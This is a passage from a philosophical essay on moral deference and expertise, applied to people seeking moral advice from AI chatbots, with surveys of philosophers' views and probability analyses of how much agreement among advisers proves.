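Hills's own explanation is that deference does not provide moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, which Hills describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why the brother acted wrongly can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and judge a similar case with different details. A woman who knew only that she should tell her sisters would not know what to do if she learned that her father had agreed to the transfers before he became ill. People acquire these abilities by practice, and hearing a verdict does not supply them.

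Hills also thinks understanding is necessary for morally worthy action, which means doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. A third shopkeeper, who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right, may have good motives. But on Hills's view he is not responding to what makes the act right, so his action lacks moral worth.

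Howell disagrees. If Sally learns from a priest that lying is wrong, she can then tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. This is a fair point, but Hills could answer that Sally is still missing something, because she isn't considering what makes lying wrong, such as the betrayal of another person's trust.

A simpler objection, made by a philosophy blogger in *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), is that relying on moral testimony may often be less than ideal, but this doesn't show that people would understand more if they ignored it. The woman could follow a reliable chatbot's verdict today and spend the next month working out why it was correct.

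Hills concedes that moral deference is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop at one should not try to copy her. Similarly, some people should develop their moral judgement by using it, perhaps with advice, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Her 2009 position was stricter. She wrote then that it was unacceptable for a mature adult to refuse to think about moral questions for herself.

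Sliwa (2017) argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, rather than a matter of explanation, and that Hills's account cannot adequately account for first-hand experience. On this view, a person who has cared for a parent with dementia might understand the brother's conduct better than a philosopher who can explain it fluently.

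### Character and authenticity

Howell makes a similar point with two invented characters. Urkel has no moral intuitions. He asks Google Morals whether causing needless pain is bad and whether it is permissible to hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. He then derives and explains the rest of morality from the answers without error. Ursula reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it, but she is poor at giving reasons. Ursula seems the better person, even though Urkel has more of the abilities on Hills's list.

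Howell concludes that deference bypasses character. A generous woman believes that she should give, wants to give and feels no selfish pang when she does, and each of these supports the others. A belief taken from an app might come without the matching desires and feelings. He compares this to learning from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera but having no wish to listen to it. Similarly, a rich man could learn from Google Morals that he should give away much of his wealth and still not want to.

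Howell thinks the problem with moral deference lies in the person who defers, not in the act. If someone can learn what is right by deferring, and finding out for himself would be a substantial burden, Howell thinks he should almost always defer. Hills doubts that deference does as much damage as Howell suggests. When people "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable, their belief may be no more connected to their other beliefs and motives than one they got from a friend. A belief from testimony may also fit well with a person's outlook from the start, or come to fit later. Howell's claim therefore looks strongest as a claim about what is likely to happen to people who defer a great deal.

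Andreas Mogensen has proposed that the unease comes from an ideal of authenticity. People expect someone's moral convictions to express who that person is, so a conviction borrowed from somebody else seems inauthentic even when it is correct. This would explain why borrowing religious or political beliefs also seems strange. Similarly, Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, find it plausible that the more central a subject is to someone's sense of identity, the more suspicious it is to defer about it.

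The value of authenticity is less clear. A man brought up to believe that sons may take what they like from their parents would be acting authentically if he emptied his father's account, but the rest of his family would much prefer him to defer.

### Deferring to an equal

Davia and Palmira's main explanation is about epistemic peers, not character. McGrath had limited the puzzle to pure deference. Davia and Palmira argue that this limit leaves only pairs of peers, and that a person has no good reason to adopt a peer's view wholesale. Philosophers who think that disagreeing peers should revise their opinions recommend moving to a view somewhere in the middle or suspending judgement, neither of which is total deference.

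Davia and Palmira think this covers cases that Hills's account misses. In one such case, a person has a moral decision to make and knows that a neurosurgeon will afterwards erase all memory of her deliberation. She will end up with no understanding whether or not she defers, but deferring still seems suspicious. Intuitions about such a strange case are weak evidence, as they partly admit.

Their explanation also assumes that two people with the same non-moral facts and the same general intellectual virtues are equally well placed to answer a moral question. Davia and Palmira do not claim to have shown this, only that anyone who uses the puzzle to argue against objective moral truth has to grant it. They accept that there may be moral experts in other cases, and that deferring to them would be fine. So they may be right about Eleanor, but they give no reason to refuse the advice of an AI system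 that is a better moral judge.

### Everyday advice

In *In defense of moral testimony*, Sliwa (2012) argues that the puzzle about moral deference comes from the examples used. In one, Sam sees a drowning child, cannot decide whether saving the child is worth ruining an expensive suit, and calls a friend to ask. Sliwa argues that the disturbing thing about Sam is his ignorance, and that given this ignorance, it is good that he called.

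More ordinary cases of moral deference seem untroubling. In Sliwa's example, Tom and Sara's parents are helping to pay for their wedding, and the couple are considering asking Tom's family, which is richer, for a larger share. They know that his parents would happily pay, but they are unsure whether it would be fair to ask, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust.

Sliwa gives two reasons why it is sensible for a couple planning a wedding to defer to a friend on a moral question about it. The couple stand to gain if the answer is yes, so a friend who isn't paying for the wedding is less likely to be biased. Some people are also better at seeing when a moral concept applies, much as an experienced doctor sees things in an X-ray that a beginner misses. Karen Jones had earlier described Peter, who sincerely opposed sexism but could recognise only flagrant cases of it. Jones thought he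 should have accepted the word of women who saw more than he did.

Pessimists can reply that taking advice differs from deferring. Tom and Sara may listen to their friend's reasons and then make up their own minds, which even Hills approves of. *A Plea for Moral Deference* (Sreenivasan 2015) describes a case to which this reply does not apply. A man's poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview, and the man does not know whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity. She tells him that a friend's couch would be perfectly good, and he believes her only because she is reliable on such matters.

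Sreenivasan sees nothing wrong with this, not even a drawback that the benefits outweigh. He points out that children rightly defer to their elders because the elders have learned more about morality, and it would be odd if that advantage vanished when the children came of age. He seems right that some adults have learned more about morality than others. However, his example stipulates that the man knows Gina is reliable. That is legitimate in an argument about whether deference is objectionable, but it assumes away the woman's difficulty with the chatbots.

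### The duty to reduce the risk of wrongdoing

David Enoch (2014) goes further and argues that deference can be morally required. He holds that, other things being equal, people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. If an expert is less likely than the woman to be mistaken, she lowers that risk by deferring, so she may be morally required to defer.

The argument is persuasive because a moral mistake often harms someone other than the person who makes it. If the woman insists on working out the answer for herself and gets it wrong, her father may never get his money back. It would be hard to justify that to him on the grounds that she had exercised her moral understanding.

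Enoch agrees with the pessimists that moral deference seems "fishy", and traces this to the emotions that normally accompany moral judgements. These emotions should be directed at what makes an act wrong, not at its wrongness in the abstract. A good daughter is angry that her father, who cannot protect himself, is losing his savings through a series of transfers. If she knew only that a reliable source had called the transfers wrong, she would have nothing so specific to be angry about. Enoch adds that people feel the same unease about any evidence that shows an act is wrong without showing why, so the problem is not specific to testimony.

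### How sure a novice must be

Under Enoch's duty, people should defer to experts, but the woman does not know whether either chatbot is one. Suppose she would answer yes-or-no questions of this kind correctly 70% of the time, and an adviser would be right 90% of the time if it were a genuine expert and 50% if it were not. If *p* is the probability that it is genuine, deferring gives her the right answer with probability 0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5 + 0.4*p*. This exceeds 0.7 only when *p* exceeds 0.5, so she should defer only if she thinks the adviser is more likely than not to be genuine.

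A bad adviser could also be less accurate than a coin toss, perhaps because it tends to tell people what they want to hear. If it is right only 30% of the time, and a genuine expert is right 90% of the time, a novice who defers has a 0.3 + 0.6*p* chance of being right, where *p* is the probability that the adviser is genuine. If she is right 70% of the time on her own, deferring improves her accuracy only when *p* is more than two-thirds. In general, the threshold is her own accuracy minus the bad adviser's, divided by the genuine expert's accuracy minus the bad adviser's.

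| Novice's own accuracy | Confidence needed if a bad adviser is right 50% of the time | Confidence needed if a bad adviser is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any above 0% | 33% |
| 60% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 75% | 83% |

People with poor judgement on a question therefore have the most to gain from deferring, and need the least confidence in an adviser to justify it. But if Cholbi is right, they may also be the worst at judging how much confidence an adviser deserves.

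The woman should compare the threshold with how confident she was, before hearing the answer, that the adviser is genuine. An answer that contradicts her own view is some evidence that the adviser is not genuine. If she starts at 50%, a bad adviser is right half the time, and she and the adviser make mistakes independently, a contradiction should lower her confidence to about 40%. The threshold already accounts for this drop, so she should not count the disagreement against the adviser again.

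The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If telling her sisters would at worst be tactless, but staying silent might seriously wrong her father, the woman can reduce her risk of serious wrongdoing by telling them, without deciding which chatbot to believe.

### Designs for AI moral advisers

Philosophers proposed AI moral advisers before people began asking general chatbots moral questions. The most ambitious proposals would hand moral decisions over to machines entirely. James Gips suggested that tireless, impartial and consistent machines might become better moral reasoners than people and should guide human decisions. Eric Dietrich thought that such machines should eventually be allowed to replace humanity.

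Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's design is more modest. They model it on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who is fully informed, impartial and consistent. According to *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024), users choose a framework of values, and the system recommends what fits it and warns them about their biases. Moral experts would program some basic constraints in advance so that nobody could get plainly immoral advice from the system.

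This design avoids several objections to deference. Users would defer about what their own values imply, which Howell considers less troubling than adopting new ones. Because the advice would follow from values they already hold, it would remain theirs in the sense that matters for authenticity. The system would also need only what Mintz-Woo calls weak expertise, which is easier to recognise.

Landes and colleagues object that such a system does not prompt users to question the values they start with. Apart from ruling out whatever the experts' constraints forbid, it would help only people whose values were already sound. They also worry that users would be quick to obey it, because people tend to think their own values are better than other people's. The constraints also bring back the novice–expert problem, since someone has to choose the experts who write them.

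Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers instead propose a Socratic assistant, which questions users and leaves the decision to them. Landes and colleagues favour this design because of the difference between telling and showing. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to rely on him, but if he points at the window, she sees the rain herself. Landes and colleagues call systems built to issue directives authority machines, and systems built to make users think inspiration machines.

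Inspiration does not require a reliable speaker. In another of their examples, Rahij jokes, as he always does, that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her new paper, and the joke makes her realise that he is right. An inspiration machine therefore seems to escape the novice–expert problem, because users would judge what it showed them without having to judge the machine.

But this works only when users can recognise the answer once something has drawn their attention to it. The woman already sees considerations on both sides, and she consulted the chatbots because she does not trust herself to weigh them. A good question might clear up her confusion, or it might not. Questions can also steer people. An assistant that asked only how her brother would feel if she exposed him would push her towards silence without asserting anything, and she might never think of the question about her father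 that it left out. Landes and colleagues accept that a machine can assert something by asking a pointed question. They also say that users will not think seriously about a machine's prompts unless they consider it worth listening to, so users still have to decide which machine deserves their attention.

Most people who want moral advice from an AI system use a general chatbot, which typically gives a verdict and its reasons together. A user can defer to the answer or use it to think through the question. Landes and colleagues would like designers to encourage reflection, but experiments are needed to find out how users actually respond.

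### If the AI is known to be reliable

Suppose everyone knew that a certain chatbot was a much better moral judge than most people. Pessimists could no longer object that users cannot identify an expert, and the chatbot would not be the user's epistemic peer. Disagreement between advisers would matter much less, because users would know which one to follow. The remaining objections would concern how relying on the chatbot affects its users and their dealings with one another.

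Lack of understanding would be a smaller problem with a chatbot than with Google Morals, at least the version that only answers yes or no. A chatbot can explain its verdict and ask the woman what she would say if her father had agreed to the transfers. She would still have to do some of the thinking herself, because the abilities Hills describes come from practice, and reading good explanations is not the same as learning to produce them.

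The objection from character would remain. Howell describes Gary, who has moral intuitions but doesn't trust them, so he looks up every moral question on Google Morals and does what it says. Howell gives him credit for wanting to get things right. But when Gary tells the truth or gives to charity, we learn only that he has this wish, not whether he is honest or generous.

Landes and colleagues add that people who rely on a machine may lose the skill it replaces. They cite research linking habitual use of GPS to a loss of the ability to find one's way. Losing that ability does little harm as long as the phone works, but they agree with the philosopher Shannon Vallor that moral skill is valuable in itself. The GPS research is only an analogy for moral skill, and other analogies point in the opposite direction. For example, they also mention a study of professional Go players whose play improved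 after they saw how AI programs approached the game.

The woman would also have to justify herself to her brother. People who make moral demands on others owe them reasons, and Howell thinks that someone who can only point to an authority has not met this obligation, even if the authority is right. Her brother could reasonably want to know what was wrong with his conduct, and he could not learn that from the chatbot's excellent record.

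These objections are stronger against a habit of deferring than against a single decision to defer. They give the woman little reason to reject a reliable answer about her father's money, since her mistake would harm him. They would matter more if she came to ask the chatbot about every awkward conversation. People can rely on friends like Tom and Sara's only occasionally, because friends have limited time and patience for other people's dilemmas, but a chatbot is available at any hour.

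The philosopher Iskra Fileva raises a further objection. According to Landes and colleagues, she holds that people have a duty to one another to exercise their own moral judgement, because a community is more likely to reach the truth when its members all think about moral questions and challenge their authorities. On this view, people who merely defer free-ride on everyone else's effort. One person's deference to a priest does little harm of this kind, but millions of people might defer to the same chatbot. Even if it were right 95% of the time, it could give them all the same wrong answers, and fewer people would have had the practice needed to notice.

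## Surveys and studies of human moral experts: disagreement and its consequences

One way to test a chatbot's moral judgment is to compare its answers with those of people who study moral questions for a living. The comparison is useful only if those people mostly agree and their training makes them better judges. Philosophers have collected evidence on both points by surveying and experimenting on their own profession.

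### What philosophers believe

The broadest evidence on agreement comes from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, reported in Bourget and Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them faculty members in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Everyone answered 40 main questions and at least ten of a further 60. The percentages below include both respondents who accepted an answer and those who leaned towards it. Some rows add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose several answers.

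| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |
| Divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one? | Yes 63%, no 13%, other 23% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to save the five? | No 56%, yes 22%, other 22% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat? | Yes 48%, no 45%, other 10% |
| Is abortion permissible in the first trimester? | Yes 82%, no 13%, other 5% |
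| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18%, other 7% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Deontologists hold that duties and rights limit what people may do to bring about good results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Each theory has the support of fewer than two in five philosophers. Philosophers largely agree about early abortion and the death penalty, and most would divert the trolley, but they are almost evenly split over eating meat. The survey also found that 62% are moral realists, who hold that there are objective moral facts. Realists must therefore think that many of their colleagues are mistaken about eating meat.

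Most of the people invited did not respond. Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and specialism, which moved the figure for abortion by little more than one percentage point, but they could not correct for other differences between philosophers who answer surveys and those who don't. The respondents also included logicians and metaphysicians, who may know little more about ethics than other educated people. Among specialists in normative ethics, 49% thought eating meat was wrong, compared with 45% of all respondents. Bourget and Chalmers cite another survey with a wider gap, in which 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat negatively. That gap may reflect ethicists' expertise, which would give someone who trusts them a reason to give up meat, or it may arise because people who already worry about animals are more likely to become ethicists. We can't tell from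 the figures which explanation is right.

The same doubt applies to bioethicists, who study moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. *Bioethicists Today* (2024), a survey of 824 U.S. bioethicists, found that their general moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues, and that these views differed in important ways from the public's. In *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey* (2024), Schonfeld, the president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, noted high levels of agreement and was largely unsurprised by the results. Bioethicists may agree because they have learned something the public has not, or because the profession attracts people with similar values.

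### Whether training improves judgement

Researchers can test whether irrelevant details change philosophers' moral judgements, even though they cannot determine whether those judgements are right. If people judge the same act differently depending on what they read just beforehand, at least some of their judgements must be mistaken.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented pairs of hypothetical cases in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected the judgments of all three groups to a similar extent. Critics could reply that the philosophers had answered too quickly, or had no settled opinions on the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) addressed these objections in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly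 all of them PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used kinds of case that most philosophers would recognise. They also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

Participants rated diverting a runaway boxcar on a scale from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating was 3.2 when they read this case first and 4.2 when they had just read about pushing or dropping a man into the boxcar's path, so the order moved the average from mildly good to mildly bad. Philosophers shifted about as much as other academics, and reflection did not detectably reduce the effect. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two acts the same rating when diverting came first and 56% did when it came second.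 The figures for other philosophers were 42% and 52%, though chance could explain the difference between the groups.

A second experiment in the same study varied the wording. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. Some participants chose between a programme that would save 200 of them and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Others read the same options described by how many would die. Of the philosophers, 32% preferred the gamble when they read about people being saved and 79% when they read about people dying. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

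If one of the options is right, these figures show how reliable the philosophers were. If the gamble is right, 32% chose correctly under one wording and 79% under the other, an average of 55.5%. If the safe programme is right, 68% and 21% chose correctly, an average of 44.5%. Either way, their average accuracy was close to that of a coin toss.

But both programmes save 200 people on average, so perhaps neither is the right answer. Mandel has argued that participants may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make their choices reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people answered the same wording differently when it came second, and that experts presumably knew the intended meaning. A more serious limit is that these are puzzles on which people feel pulled both ways. Philosophers might be much more consistent about whether to cover up a theft. Their general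 principles may also be more stable than their verdicts on cases. In 2012 the order of the cases affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing them as a side effect, but the 2015 study did not replicate this.

Tobia et al. (2013) argue that philosophers' moral intuitions deserve more trust than other people's only if they are both different and better. They compared how philosophers and laypeople judged their own acts with how they judged someone else's. The distinction affected both groups about equally, but in opposite directions. The philosophers' intuitions were therefore different but not visibly better.

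Philosophical training seems to improve some skills. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on short mathematical problems with a tempting wrong answer, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Some philosophers have therefore defended their intuitions by saying that experiments on laypeople show nothing about experts. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the "expertise defense". Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and laypeople on five known biases. The ethicists did slightly better on some of them but were not immune.

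*Beyond All-or-Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* (2021) argues that researchers should ask under which conditions philosophers exercise their expertise successfully, instead of whether they are experts at all. It reasons that people who understand a moral problem better should, other things being equal, judge it better. This is plausible, but the paper only offers hypotheses about the conditions and does not test them. Until someone tests them, a novice who knows that an adviser has studied ethics has good reason to expect well-made arguments but much weaker reason to expect correct verdicts.

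Conduct might be another sign of expertise. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors on matters such as voting, answering students' emails and eating meat, and found little evidence that the ethicists behaved better. This does not show that their opinions are wrong, since a doctor who smokes may still be right about smoking. But noticeably better behaviour would have given laypeople a way to recognise ethicists' expertise without assessing their arguments.

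### Disagreement as a threat to moral knowledge

McGrath argues from disagreements like the one over eating meat that controversial moral beliefs are not knowledge. In *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, Cosker-Rowland (2019) illustrates the argument with McGrath's example of two friends who plan to catch a train. One thinks it leaves at quarter past and the other at half past. Unless one has reason to think that the other made the mistake, neither knows when the train leaves. That reason must be independent of the dispute. Finding that the other friend used an old timetable would count, but insisting that she must be wrong because the train leaves at quarter past would not.

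McGrath thinks people know the earth is old even though some dispute it. She therefore allows people to dismiss opponents who disagree with a widespread consensus or with the experts. Neither exception applies to the dispute over eating meat, because there is no consensus and, she thinks, nobody can tell who the moral experts are.

Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that her argument would still undermine knowledge of the earth's age. Some creationists regard their pastors as the experts and say that God planted the fossils to make the earth look old, so the fossil record is not an undisputed check on who is right. Cosker-Rowland answers that people may prefer the theory that involves fewer kinds of things when theories are otherwise equal, and the creationists' theory needs a supernatural being who plants evidence. This answer seems good, but it does not help with moral disputes, because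 two people who disagree about eating meat may agree completely about what exists.

Decker and Groll's other example is a dispute that experiments could settle. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant discussed a game show in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Vos Savant correctly said that switching improves the odds. People with doctorates in mathematics wrote to tell her she was wrong, and the controversy died down only after about 1,000 school experiments confirmed her answer. No such experiment can settle the moral question of whether the woman in the earlier example should tell her sisters about her brother's transfers.

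### Experts as advisers

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey separates two threats that disagreement poses to expertise. The first is that a field might have no experts, if expertise requires knowledge and disagreement destroys knowledge. Lackey replies that one side might still reliably give correct answers, which may be enough for expertise. The second is that disagreement can leave novices unable to tell which side is reliable.

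Lackey thinks this problem is worst for people who treat experts as authorities. She criticises Linda Zagzebski's account, adapted from the political philosopher Joseph Raz, in which an authority's testimony replaces a person's own reasons for belief and is not weighed against them.

Raz argues that a person who sometimes overrules a better judge will do worse than one who never does. Zagzebski cites experiments in which people predict whether a light will flash red or green. If it flashes green 75% of the time, people tend to guess green 75% of the time, which makes them right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. By the same logic, someone who has found a better judge should follow that judge on every question.

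The argument assumes that the person has identified the better judge. Lackey points out that someone who grew up among white supremacists might conscientiously conclude that the group's teachers are authorities. A churchgoer who accepts her pastor as a moral authority would have to believe him if he said women are morally inferior to men, because his word would replace all her evidence to the contrary. Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers rather than authorities. The churchgoer can then weigh the pastor's claim against what she knows about women, reject it, and trust him less in future.

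This suits the woman with two chatbots, since she does not have to decide which to obey. She can accept one chatbot's point about her father's money and the other's about her brother's work. But Raz's point still holds. Her own judgement may be poor, and if one chatbot is much better, she will sometimes reject advice she should have followed.

### Whether disagreement is as bad as it looks

Surveys of philosophers exaggerate moral disagreement because they cover famous controversies and omit questions such as whether people may torture strangers for fun. McGrath can accept this, since she doubts only controversial beliefs. But this is little comfort to novices, who seldom need advice on questions that everyone answers the same way.

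Some of the people who disagree may also be better judges than others. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman considers what would follow if everyone's moral judgement deserved equal weight. He sees nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but a 2014 Gallup poll found that a large majority of Americans do, so he would have to become highly confident that it is wrong. If he counted people all over the world, he would probably also have to become uncertain whether women should be men's equals. If he counted past generations, he might even have to doubt that slavery is wrong, although he is not convinced that most people in history accepted it.

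McGrath concedes that people have not always been moral peers, citing abolitionists, who could reasonably think themselves better judges because financial interests in the slave trade had probably distorted their opponents' judgement. Even a novice could have noticed those interests. McGrath then asks whether any current controversy is so one-sided. Most people eat meat and so have an interest in believing that it is permissible, which may be a reason to give their opinion less weight. But some of their opponents have built careers on arguing against eating meat. A novice would probably find it harder to decide which of these interests matters more than to see what slave traders had to gain.

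A more hopeful reply is that ethics is young. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960, so it might still make progress. Bourget and Chalmers provide a small test, because they asked some of the same questions in 2009 and 2020. Among philosophers who responded both times, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points. The largest change was 5.9 points towards not diverting the trolley, the minority view. Eleven years is a short time, and many philosophers in 2020 thought that philosophy had made at least a little progress. But these figures do not suggest that philosophers are converging, and Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that philosophy tends towards the truth.

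The strongest evidence of agreement comes from hospitals, where clinical ethicists advise staff, patients and families. Watson and Guidry-Grimes, both clinical ethicists, describe a department of four in *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*. One follows Kant, one thinks moral judgement depends on the particulars of each case, one is a pragmatist, and one refuses to commit to any approach. They still agree about what to recommend in the vast majority of cases. Clinical ethicists generally accept, for example, that patients capable of making decisions may refuse any treatment, and that anyone deciding for a patient should represent the patient's own wishes. Many of the remaining uncertainties are factual, such as whether a patient is in pain.

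This is two ethicists' account of their own colleagues, and nobody seems to have counted the cases. The four may also agree partly because they work under the same laws and hospital policies. Watson and Guidry-Grimes admit that clinical ethicists rarely get good feedback. They use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and closely reflects skill, and "wicked" ones, where it is missing or distorted. A surgeon can usually tell whether an operation has worked, but an ethicist who advised a family to stop treatment may never find out whether the advice was good.

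Still, their work shows that people can share practical principles without sharing a theory, and some of these principles apply outside hospitals. The woman's father can no longer decide about his money, so she could ask what he would have wanted when he was well. If he had always insisted on paying anyone who helped him, the transfers might seem more acceptable, though the secrecy would still need explaining.

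### Testing AI advisers against expert opinion

An evaluator could mark a chatbot's moral answers against what experts agree on. A chatbot that told doctors to overrule capable patients who refuse surgery would fail, and users would be right to avoid it. But passing would be only weak evidence that the chatbot gives good advice on questions where experts have no consensus, such as eating meat or family money, and these are the questions people most need advice on. Tests made of easy questions that novices can mark themselves have the same limitation.

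Even a strong consensus may be wrong. An answer key based on respectable opinion in a society that accepted slavery would have penalised an adviser for correctly condemning it. A key based on current expert opinion would similarly penalise a chatbot for correcting any mistake that today's experts share. The evaluator would also have to choose whom to count as experts, since a chatbot cannot agree with both US bioethicists and the US public on questions where the two groups disagree.

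An evaluator could avoid these problems by testing whether a chatbot reports expert opinion accurately. If it says that philosophers are almost evenly split over eating meat, anyone can check this against the survey without making a moral judgement. The test would not show whether the chatbot's own advice about eating meat is right.

The experiments on order and wording suggest another test, which users can run themselves. The woman could describe her situation to the same chatbot in two separate conversations, starting once with her brother's years of caring for their father and once with the missing money. If she included the same facts both times and the chatbot reversed its advice, at least one answer would be wrong. Consistent advice could still be wrong. A human expert might not do better, since the order of the cases easily swayed the professional philosophers.

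### What an adviser should do when experts are split

On a question that divides experts, an adviser could give a verdict, report the split or decline to answer.

A verdict is the easiest kind of advice to act on, but also the riskiest for someone who treats the adviser as an authority, because she hears one side of a dispute as if the question were settled. A verdict is more defensible when one side clearly relies on false information or has an obvious financial stake, as the defenders of the slave trade did. An adviser who presented such a dispute as balanced would mislead people.

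Reporting how experts are split is more honest about the uncertainty, but the numbers depend on whom the adviser counts. "45% of philosophers" and "60% of ethicists" could both describe opposition to eating meat. A percentage alone also gives the user no reasons to weigh. Lackey notes that people who disagree about abortion mostly agree on which issues are central, such as the mother's rights, whether a fetus is a person and what people owe to those who depend on them. An adviser that explained these issues would help the user see which of them her decision depends on.

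Sometimes knowing how experts are split is enough to decide what to do. Hardly anyone who thinks eating meat is permissible thinks it is compulsory, so a person who gives it up does nothing wrong according to either side. The woman might similarly respect the concerns behind both chatbots' answers by speaking to her brother first and telling her sisters soon afterwards, provided that the transfers stopped in the meantime. But the cautious course can require a great sacrifice, as it does for someone who continues a pregnancy she does not want. Knowing how experts are split is not enough for her to decide whether to make that sacrifice.

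Declining is reasonable when the answer depends on facts the adviser lacks, such as whether the father agreed to the transfers before he became ill. Even then, asking about them would be more useful. As a general policy for disputed questions, declining leaves people without help when they most need it, and they still have to act. If the woman does nothing, the transfers continue. Declining isn't neutral either, because someone has to decide which questions count as disputed. In a society that accepted slavery, an adviser that refused to discuss whether it was wrong would have helped the slave owners.

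For most disputed questions, an adviser could combine these approaches by setting out the main positions and what each depends on, then offering its own opinion as one more piece of evidence. That would fit Lackey's view of experts as advisers. This would be harder to do well for the woman than for someone asking about meat, because no survey covers a situation as particular as hers. A chatbot that told her how ethicists would divide over her brother would be guessing, and she would have no way to check.

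## Comparing advisers with one another: how much agreement proves

No survey covers the woman's situation, but she can run a small one herself by asking more chatbots. Suppose she asks ten, and eight advise her to tell her sisters. If each was right 70% of the time and they made their mistakes independently, that majority would justify more than 99% confidence that the advice is right. If they all make the same mistakes, it justifies little more confidence than a single answer would.

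### Goldman's guru

Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers repeating his opinion give an outsider no more reason to accept it than the guru alone does. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person is no further evidence for it if all four people took it uncritically from the same source.

Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose adviser A tells a novice that some claim is true, and adviser B then says the same. The novice needs the likelihood ratio for the two answers together. The probability that both say yes is the probability that A does, multiplied by the probability that B does given that A has. The ratio for the pair is therefore:

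(chance that A says yes if the claim is true ÷ chance that A says yes if it is false) × (chance that B then agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that B then agrees if it is false)

The bracket about A is the ratio the novice would use after hearing A alone, so the bracket about B contains everything B adds. If B follows A blindly, B is certain to agree with A whether the claim is true or false. The bracket about B is then 1 ÷ 1, and B's agreement does not change the novice's confidence.

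This can happen even if B doesn't follow A blindly. If B agrees with A only 40% of the time, but equally often whether A's claim is true or false, the bracket is still 1. Goldman called someone like this a "non-discriminating reflector" of A. B's agreement adds evidence only if B is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

The table shows what a novice who starts at even odds should believe after both advisers say yes, if A is right 70% of the time.

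| Adviser B | Agrees with A if the claim is true | Agrees with A if the claim is false | Novice's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Goes along with A at random | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Nearly always agrees with A | 95% | 80% | 73% |
| Copies A but catches half of A's mistakes | 100% | 50% | 82% |
| Is right 70% of the time, conditionally independent of A | 70% | 30% | 84% |

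In the last row, the two ratios of 7/3 multiply to give odds of 49/9, or a probability of 84%. In the middle row, 0.95 ÷ 0.80 is only about 1.19, so B's agreement raises the novice's confidence by three points. The adviser who catches mistakes comes from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, in which a student called Chad copies his logic exam answers from his friend Beth and has a 50% chance of noticing each of her errors. Even though he copies, his agreement is worth nearly as much as an independent opinion.

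A novice therefore needs some idea of how B reached the opinion. Goldman thought B's agreement would count if B had formed the opinion independently, as a second eyewitness does, or had tested A's reasons against objections that A had not considered. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that novices could assume experts are independent unless they have reason to think otherwise. Goldman answered that this assumption is unsafe because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group.

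The larger side in a dispute may therefore have the weaker case. In Goldman's example, even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how the two groups form their beliefs should not side with the creationists.

But dependence between advisers is not always a bad sign. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) criticises a proof by Finnur Dellsén that agreement is more reliable among experts who decide for themselves. Experts who influence one another agree more often, and Dellsén's proof assumes that all of this extra agreement is on falsehoods. Yet one expert might show another why a tempting alternative is wrong, so that both reach a truth that neither would have reached alone. How much their agreement proves still depends on how much more often they agree on truths than on falsehoods.

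### Coady's objection

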